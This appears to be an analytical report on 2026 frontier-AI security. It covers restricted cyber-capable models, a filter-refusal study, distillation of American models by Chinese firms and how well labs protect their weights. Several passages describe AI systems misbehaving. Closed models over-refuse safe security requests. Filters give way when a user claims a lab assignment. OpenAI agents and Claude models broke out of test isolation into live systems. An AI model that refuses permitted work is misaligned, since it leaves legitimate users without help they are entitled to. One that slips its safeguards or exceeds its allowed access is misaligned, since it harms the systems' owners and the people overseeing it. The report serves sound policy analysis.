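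The restricted model and the public one now seem to be the same. Liu, a blogger who enrolled in OpenAI's programme and applied to Anthropic's, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 is identical to the public Fable 5.1 except that it has looser safeguards for vetted users. So by December 2026 almost anyone can sign up to use a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic withheld in April, though most people still can't get its full help with exploits.

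An outsider can now get much of what the Discord group got by finding a jailbreak for the public model, which is easier because it doesn't require knowing a contractor or guessing an address.

### The export control directive

A jailbreak also prompted the strictest government limit so far. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it cut off all customers.

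In a letter that RUSI quotes, Lutnick gave national security as the reason. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether adversaries could exploit a perceived weakness in the model's safeguards. Anthropic and the White House then began working on a way to judge how serious such weaknesses are.

The suspension did not last. Cyber Security News later reported that Anthropic was to redeploy Mythos 5, and the company widened access to it in August. The directive therefore no longer blocks the models, but these steps do not establish whether the Commerce Department withdrew it, replaced it or allowed an exception.

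A rule based on nationality is poorly suited to preventing leaks like those of 2026. It would cut off NATO staff whom Anthropic had approved, but it would not stop an American contractor from sharing a login. It could slow a foreign spy who needed an account, although spies are experienced at using other people's accounts.

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily show the US government some new models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. CyberScoop describes the order as scaled back and notes that he signed it hours after Anthropic announced its 150 new partners. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under published legal powers.

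### How much work an answer leaves

Once the public has the model, the restriction depends on filters that can distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. Saebo and colleagues tested how well ten models and their filters do this with 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities. In each task, the model had to explain a flaw, then produce a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and finally write an exploit.

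In this test, explaining a flaw counts as safe and writing an exploit as risky. A proof of concept may be either, so three security experts rated how close a minimal correct answer would bring an attacker to a working attack.

| Score | What the answer gives an attacker |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Proof that the flaw is real and reachable, such as a crash |
| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls |
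| 3 | A strong, reusable building block for an exploit |
| 4 | A working attack, or one that needs only trivial changes |

At the clinic, an overlong name that only crashes the booking form would score 1, and one that makes the server expose patient records would score 4. Saebo and colleagues counted scores up to 2 as safe and higher scores as risky. The experts chose the same score in only about half of all comparisons, but they agreed on whether it was safe or risky in 82%.

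Saebo and colleagues checked whether the scores were meaningful by giving two open-weight models finished proofs of concept and asking for exploits. With a proof of concept that scored 4, a DeepSeek model succeeded in 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without one. With a proof of concept that scored 3, the model succeeded in 17 of 24, up from 14.

The filters made little use of such differences. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 low-risk ones. Those five refused between 28% and 62% of all safe requests. Claude Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs of concept more often than high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of correct refusals fell from 54.5% to 20.8% when the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment.

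The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests. Because attackers can use one of these models instead, honest users bear much of the burden of the filters on closed models. The filters are still of some use, because RUSI judged in mid-2026 that closed models still had an advantage in the most difficult exploit work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, the leading commercial models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. Vetting would have helped only if Hugging Face had completed it before the attack.

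### Thousands of unpatched flaws

Restricting access to a model means guarding both the model and the list of flaws that approved users find with it. A thief who wants to attack software immediately may prefer the list, because it is small enough to email and the approved users have already done the searching.

Anthropic reports flaws in free software to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives those for November.

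| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for each one that maintainers patched. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported new flaws.

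That figure is probably too pessimistic. Maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and they will decide that others are not worth fixing. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some of them will be false alarms. But a flaw counts as patched as soon as the maintainer releases a fix, and users can take a long time to install it, as the spread of WannaCry showed.

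More flaws have not reached a maintainer at all. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before any checking. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. About 28,000 had been neither reviewed by those firms nor reported. The 94% rate cannot be applied to these, because the firms review the most serious candidates first.

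People now limit how quickly flaws are fixed. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks.

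Thousands of flaws remain secret while they wait for someone to check or fix them, although Anthropic, unlike the agencies in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, does not keep flaws in order to use them. Anthropic, six security firms and the maintainers of 680 projects hold information about these flaws, and the Glasswing partners keep separate lists for their own software. Most entries are not finished exploits, but that offers less protection than it used to because a model can now do much of the work needed to finish them.

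Anthropic takes a useful precaution by publishing a hash of each finding. The hash is a short code computed from the finding's details, which cannot practically be recovered from it. Anthropic can later prove that it knew of a flaw on a certain date without having revealed where it was. It names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends, normally after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. If maintainers keep falling behind, Anthropic will have to choose between publishing flaws that have no patch and keeping them secret for longer.

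### The NSA's warning of December 2026

Some discoveries can't be patched in two weeks. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster method could weaken every product that depends on the same problem. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) explains that outside cryptographers found the method needs far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

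Two days later, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed faster adoption, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

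The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. It may have meant Anthropic's published result, but it referred to several companies, and its guidance did not change the standards that Anthropic's models had attacked. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators in the guidance to remove several other encryption methods, some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that anyone had broken these methods. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts have seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

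If the companies have found something they have not published, they may need to keep it secret for years. A June executive order gives agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 to finish the transition. As with training methods, limits on outgoing data would offer little protection. A later upgrade also can't protect messages an adversary has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, hoping to read it later.

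In 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue but did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. This time it urged the public to act quickly without saying what was wrong. Withholding the details gives adversaries less information to use, but it also makes it hard for a bank to decide which systems to replace first. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could have its own reasons for saying little.

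### Does restriction help enough?

The most common complaint about restricted release is that it favours large firms. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company with early access can find flaws that its smaller competitors cannot. RUSI sees the same problem between countries. Governments that fear suddenly losing access may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. AI companies that negotiate access individually with the US government have little power to refuse its demands.

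Large firms write much of the software that small organisations use. Everyone who updates Firefox, including small clinics, gets Mozilla's 271 fixes. That justifies giving Mozilla early access to the model, but it doesn't justify denying access to a small consultancy that could protect the model just as well. Anthropic's application scheme may help such consultancies if Anthropic judges applicants by their security rather than their size.

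Critics also argue that restriction gains very little time. Anthropic released a public model of the same class nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in the meantime, and other developers were catching up. Nine weeks is still useful to a company that can patch a serious flaw in two. Volunteer maintainers of free software could do much less in that time, and by 22 May they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

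The volunteer maintainers probably needed help more than a longer head start. At launch, Anthropic offered 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but not for the time maintainers spend checking them.

The third objection is that restricting a model makes it a target. The Discord channel existed to find unreleased models, so secrecy was part of the attraction. Restriction still did some good. Although it failed on the first day, the leak is known to have given access to a handful of people, while a general release in April would have given it to everyone before Mozilla and the other partners had finished their first patches.

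The unpatched flaws are a stronger reason for concern because they will remain valuable after rival models catch up with Mythos. Anthropic could keep its own list of them short by searching more slowly when maintainers fall behind, but the flaws would still be in the software, and someone else with an equally good model could find them.

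## Copying restricted models through their answers, 2024 to 2026

Distillation lets a rival acquire much of a model's ability without stealing its weights or joining a restricted programme. The rival sends the model millions of questions through ordinary accounts and trains its own model on the answers. The US government says Chinese companies have been distilling American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the terms of use.

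### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company's model writes decent code but reviews it poorly. The company wants the model to spot mistakes like the missing length check in the clinic's booking form, and a competitor's model already does this well.

1. The company prepares tens of thousands of prompts, each asking for a review of a different piece of code.
2. It sends them to the better model through many accounts and saves the answers, with any reasoning the model shows. The reasoning is valuable because it gives the method as well as the verdict.
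3. It filters the answers, discarding refusals, duplicates and mistakes. Code suits this step well, since the company can run a program to see whether an alleged flaw is real.
4. It trains its own model on what is left, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the saved answers.

Companies have also used a stronger model, Claude, to generate practice tasks or grade another model's attempts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earned high grades.

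The new model learns to behave like the old one on the kinds of prompt the company chose. It doesn't receive the old model's weights, and it may not learn abilities that the prompts never drew out.

Copying a model through its answers transfers its safeguards poorly. The answers do not contain the original's filters or account monitoring. They do contain its refusals, but if a company discards those in step 3, its own model has no refusals to imitate. Anthropic therefore considers copies unlikely to keep the original's protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in one test. But Z.ai could have added its own refusal training, so this result also reflects the company's choices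 after any copying.

### Anthropic's February 2026 report

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it tried to copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
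| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

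These details make the accusation more credible than a total alone would, but Anthropic did not publish the account records behind them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China and used the report to argue for them. Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Lawfare mentions a case in which Google counted 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

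### What the copying costs

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the companies collected 32 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would have paid about $480,000, roughly 0.6% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the share would be even smaller. At $125 per million tokens, the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview's output, the same number of tokens would have cost $4 million.

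Copying costs more than the comparison suggests, because a company still has to build a model good enough to learn from the answers and pay for the chips to train it. Anthropic itself writes that copying on this scale requires advanced chips.

On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost $4,500. In its technical report on V3, the company put the model's training cost at $5.6 million, a figure US agencies call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other American models, but even a hundred times as many exchanges would add only $450,000. The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent to make models that could give those answers.

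### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the US government made the accusation formally and widened it to six companies. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests.

| Company | Models it allegedly copied | Abilities it allegedly sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Legal work, writing, answering questions, acting as an agent |
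| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | Claude, GPT | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and services that pass requests to many models and strip out details about the user. They also used "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that get around the ban on customers in China. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. If a developer blocked one path, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

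The agencies do not list finding or exploiting software flaws among the abilities for the first five companies in the table. The closest ability they list is software engineering, which matters because a model that understands code well can often identify where it will fail. For Z.AI, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions only reasoning.

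The advisory is detailed, but outsiders can check little of it. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and abilities without explaining how the agencies know. Some of the most striking evidence, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's February report, so the two documents are not fully independent. The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, and a weaker claim than saying the government directed the companies.

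Some of the dates do not fit either. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during the year, so the agencies may have meant later versions.

The accused have said little in public. When the White House made a similar claim in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In June, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to questions from Axios, which reported the claim in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Neither SecureWorld's report on the September advisory nor CyberScoop's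 *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes a reply from the companies or from Beijing. CyberScoop also notes that American AI companies are themselves defending lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

### Does hacking skill pass to the copy?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 is the best public test of copying a model through its answers, because the agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the scores more exactly.

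| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for developing exploits against Chrome | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best US models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and the testers gave the model a way in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own.

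The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at exploits because of how Moonshot made it. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Claude would collect many good programming answers but very few good exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured an exploit-writing ability that ordinary accounts could hardly access.

It is plausible that American models' filters keep hacking skill out of copies, but GLM-5.2 is evidence against this. CAISI (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its security skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If Z.ai did copy American models and the filters worked, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind in security than in overall ability, but it was slightly less far behind.

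Timing may explain some of Kimi K3's weakness. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and cut off all customers three days later because of the export control directive. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most 37 days to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them.

The results best fit the idea that copying passes on skill at finding flaws more easily than skill at exploiting them. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios, but it completed none of the 41 exploits. Mythos Preview's security skill grew out of general gains in coding and reasoning, so a company that copies good programming answers may get a fair amount of flaw-finding ability without asking about security. Its model could probably find the missing check in the clinic's booking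 form but might still fail to build the full exploit chain.

Later models will be harder to judge this way. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit-writing skill before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score may now mean either that the model never acquired the skill or that the developer removed it. In the second case, someone with the weights may be able to train it back in.

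### Countermeasures and who pays for them

The agencies recommend that AI companies detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with one another. Developers also hide their models' reasoning.

Detection has to link accounts, because each one may look harmless. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could easily reach in a few months. The signs are shared payment details, synchronised timing, and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

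Even a good detector will flag many honest users. Suppose a developer has ten million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education accounts, start-ups and security research programmes because these were the routes fraudsters used most often. The extra checks therefore fall on the people these schemes are meant for, who have little money or a good reason to ask about security flaws.

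Hiding a model's reasoning deprives copiers of the most useful training material. DeepSeek tried to get around this by giving Claude a finished response and asking it to write out the thinking that might have led there. The result may not match what the model actually did, but it can still teach a method. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning traces that could have made such copying cheaper. Hiding the reasoning also affects honest users, since a programmer who receives only a verdict on a piece of code has to redo more of the work to check it.

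Altering the answers is the most controversial measure. The agencies suggest giving suspected copiers shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, or changes of style, without telling them. A copier who knew would move to another account, and the agencies say that some of the companies already test answers for signs of tampering. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but developers would first have to know who those people are. SecureWorld observes that honest customers who use a model heavily may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. For example, if the clinic's software vendor sent thousands of files for security review and the developer mistook it for a copier, a shallow answer could miss a real flaw, and the vendor would have no reason to look again.

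Sharing signals would help because the copiers spread their requests across several developers and cloud companies, none of which sees the whole pattern. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies and the authorities. *The AI Security Landscape*, published testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls for building on existing arrangements of this kind. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory doesn't say who should run a wider exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. The companies are also competitors, and some of the data they would exchange describes customers who have done nothing wrong.

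None of these measures undoes copying that has already happened. Even if a developer closes 24,000 accounts, whoever collected the answers still has them and may already have used them to train an open-weight model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An adversary who wants no filters and no monitoring has to wait until a good enough open-weight model appears. That wait is usually measured by taking the open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it.

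*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest general figure for the lag, as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

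Benchmarks can make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare their models for.

On security tasks, the lag seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The seven-month figure came from simulated network attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's security index. The two groups use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

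When open-weight models catch up, they are cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

### Copying or independent progress?

A short lag does not prove copying, because Chinese companies also employ good researchers, read the same published papers as everyone else and train their own models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work, and Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part". Neither has published a measurement of how good the models would have been without it.

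The volumes alone cannot settle the question. At the 2,000 tokens per exchange assumed earlier, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a base model. But developers use far less data in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and act as an agent, so 26 billion tokens could make a large difference there.

Nobody in these disputes has accused Amazon of this kind of copying, so its Ergo model gives a rough idea of what a company can do without it. Ergo reached the level of Claude Fable 5 in about six months, and by Raschka's measure the Chinese leader was about three months ahead of Ergo. Copying might account for some of that lead, but so might differences in money, staff, priorities and design, and one pair of models is not enough to separate these causes. If copying explained the whole lead, stopping it completely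 would delay the best open-weight models by about three months.

### How long restriction delays an adversary

Restricting access to a model delays companies that depend on copying it, because they have to wait until they can send it questions. A company working independently can catch up without ever using the model. The table therefore uses two starting dates to estimate when an open-weight model might become as good at security work as Mythos Preview. It adds AISI's lag of four to seven months to the dates on which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched the public Fable 5.

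| How its developer catches up | Starting date | After four months | After seven months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent work | 7 April 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| Copying the public model | 9 June 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 9 January 2027 |

Restricting the model therefore added at most nine weeks to a delay that would have existed anyway, and probably less, because a copier could start earlier with GPT-5.5. An adversary who steals the weights or gets into an approved user's account doesn't have to wait.

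The dates could also be too early. AISI warns that its lag figure cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploits in July, which suggests that open-weight models may take longer to manage the hardest work. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months also supports the later dates.

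Even the later dates leave defenders little time. By 2 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the flaws the company had reported to them.

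## How well AI companies guard their weights in 2026

An adversary who steals a model's weights immediately gets the model without its filters or account monitoring, and may get capabilities that no customer can access. Anthropic's public and restricted models appear to differ only in their safeguards, so stealing the weights of either would probably give a thief the same capabilities. By July 2026 the company also had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Anthropic describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Outsiders can't copy Model 2 through customer accounts, so anyone who wants it has to break in or recruit someone with access.

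### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at SL3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but not skilled hackers working for a state. Reuters could not independently verify the account (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

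Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection, since an outsider has to rely on sources such as published policies, incident reports and interviews. But the lack of access could just as easily have made the rating too high as too low. RAND could have missed defences that Anthropic keeps secret, or weaknesses such as a forgotten backup or a shared administrator password.

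Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had judged leading AI companies to be roughly at that level. The two judgements are fairly close, but they may rely on much of the same public information.

The difference between being at SL3 and just below it could matter a lot. Suppose a company has every SL3 measure except the rule that several people must approve a full copy of the weights. It would be just below SL3, with the gap that an insider like Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits, would need to steal the weights. A company that falls short of SL3 may also be vulnerable to its own staff and to criminals, who are far more numerous than the Chinese state hackers most of the discussion has been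 about.

### What the companies acknowledge

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Faisal writes that the company treated two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

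Anthropic had already chosen not to design its May 2025 ASL-3 measures to stop much the same attackers, because it expected its model to add little to what they could do. Mythos Preview made that reason much weaker.

The exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" may also cover more people than the phrase suggests. Anthropic's 2025 definition is based on access to the systems that process the weights. Read literally, it could include staff at an outside company that runs the computers, not only an expert spy who has spent years getting hired.

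Several incidents in 2026 involved much simpler failures. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took model weights. The dates and the means of access fit the Discord group's use of the model, so this may be the same case.

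Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" and flaws in the models' behaviour for other incidents in which Claude got into real computer systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security practices*, 2026). In three of them, a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access.

OpenAI has had security failures too. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company with Claude's help, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the company's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of its internal research systems. The barriers around its internal secrets were therefore weaker than it had intended.

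An intruder can get into one part of a company without reaching its weights. RAND's scheme layers defences so that others remain when some fail. Still, these incidents involved contractors, a small security firm and models under test. A state has more money and patience than anyone involved, and it can try several routes at once.

OpenAI now asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and their users to secure the systems they control. It has also reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence workers are likely to know how a foreign service recruits an employee, a problem ordinary software security staff rarely face. The reported ratings do not cover Google DeepMind or Meta, so they don't show whether those companies are better or worse protected.

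### What SL5 would take

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) breaks RAND's highest security level, SL5, into 43 controls for facilities, hardware and staff, with a target of 2028 to 2029. Rosen has a shorter list. She wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. RAND's 2024 description of SL5 helps explain how each of these measures would work.

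A remote hacker cannot simply log in to an isolated network, but researchers still need to take out test results and corrected code. Before a file of test results leaves, reviewers check that it contains test results and that there is a good reason to move it. Because a thief could hide pieces of the weights in an ordinary-looking file, RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month also applies to the total taken out. At that rate, a thief who fooled the reviewers every time would still need 20 months to take a terabyte.

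The hardware control keeps readable weights inside a tamper-proof device. Everywhere else, on disks and cables, the weights are encrypted and only the device has the key, so a stolen disk is useless to a thief. The device decrypts the weights internally, runs an approved program and sends out only the model's answers. Even an administrator has no command for copying the weights in readable form. If someone opens the case or loads different software, the device can erase the key. The weak point is the device itself, because a design flaw or a part altered at the factory could expose the weights. The company therefore needs to know who made each component.

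Restricting staff access reduces the risk of theft partly by limiting how many people can copy the weights and partly by requiring them to act together. Suppose 20 employees can copy the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is 18%. If every copy requires two people, a theft needs at least two willing employees, and the chance of that is 1.7%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee may recruit another, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

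Some of this work has to start long before a company needs it. If a new chip with the necessary protections takes three years to design and manufacture, and a secure data centre takes two years to build, a company that wants both ready in January 2029 would have to start on the chip in January 2026 and the data centre in January 2027. It can tighten a password rule in an afternoon, but it can't easily move the walls of a working data centre or replace all its chips. Staff checks are quicker, but the company has to do them before giving someone access.

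A company that waits until it has a dangerous model to improve its security would therefore have to keep that model on less secure equipment for years, or leave it unused. Government help could shorten the wait, and RAND thought in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require it. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

### Training methods are harder to guard than weights

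Even perfect security for the weights would not protect what a company's researchers know about building better models. RAND calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and lists 44 ways to steal it, separate from its list for weights.

An insight might be that training on certain material last gives the same result with half the computation. A researcher could explain this to a rival over dinner. At 1 megabit a second, a ten-kilobyte written description would take less than a tenth of a second to send, while a terabyte of weights would take 93 days.

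More people also need to know how a model is trained than need access to its weights. Researchers can use a model without seeing its weights, but they have to understand a training method to improve it. Knowledge of failed experiments is valuable too, because a rival who has it needn't pay to repeat them. Researchers who change jobs keep what they know, even after their old employer takes back their laptops and closes their accounts.

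Attackers also target conversations among staff. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The Mercor theft, which helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview, also exposed this kind of company knowledge, and neither theft required access to a model's weights.

A company can divide its research so that each team knows only part of the method. It can also let one team use another's results without learning how the other team got them. This limits what a single employee can give away, but it makes research harder, because people often solve a problem by hearing how someone on another team solved a similar one.

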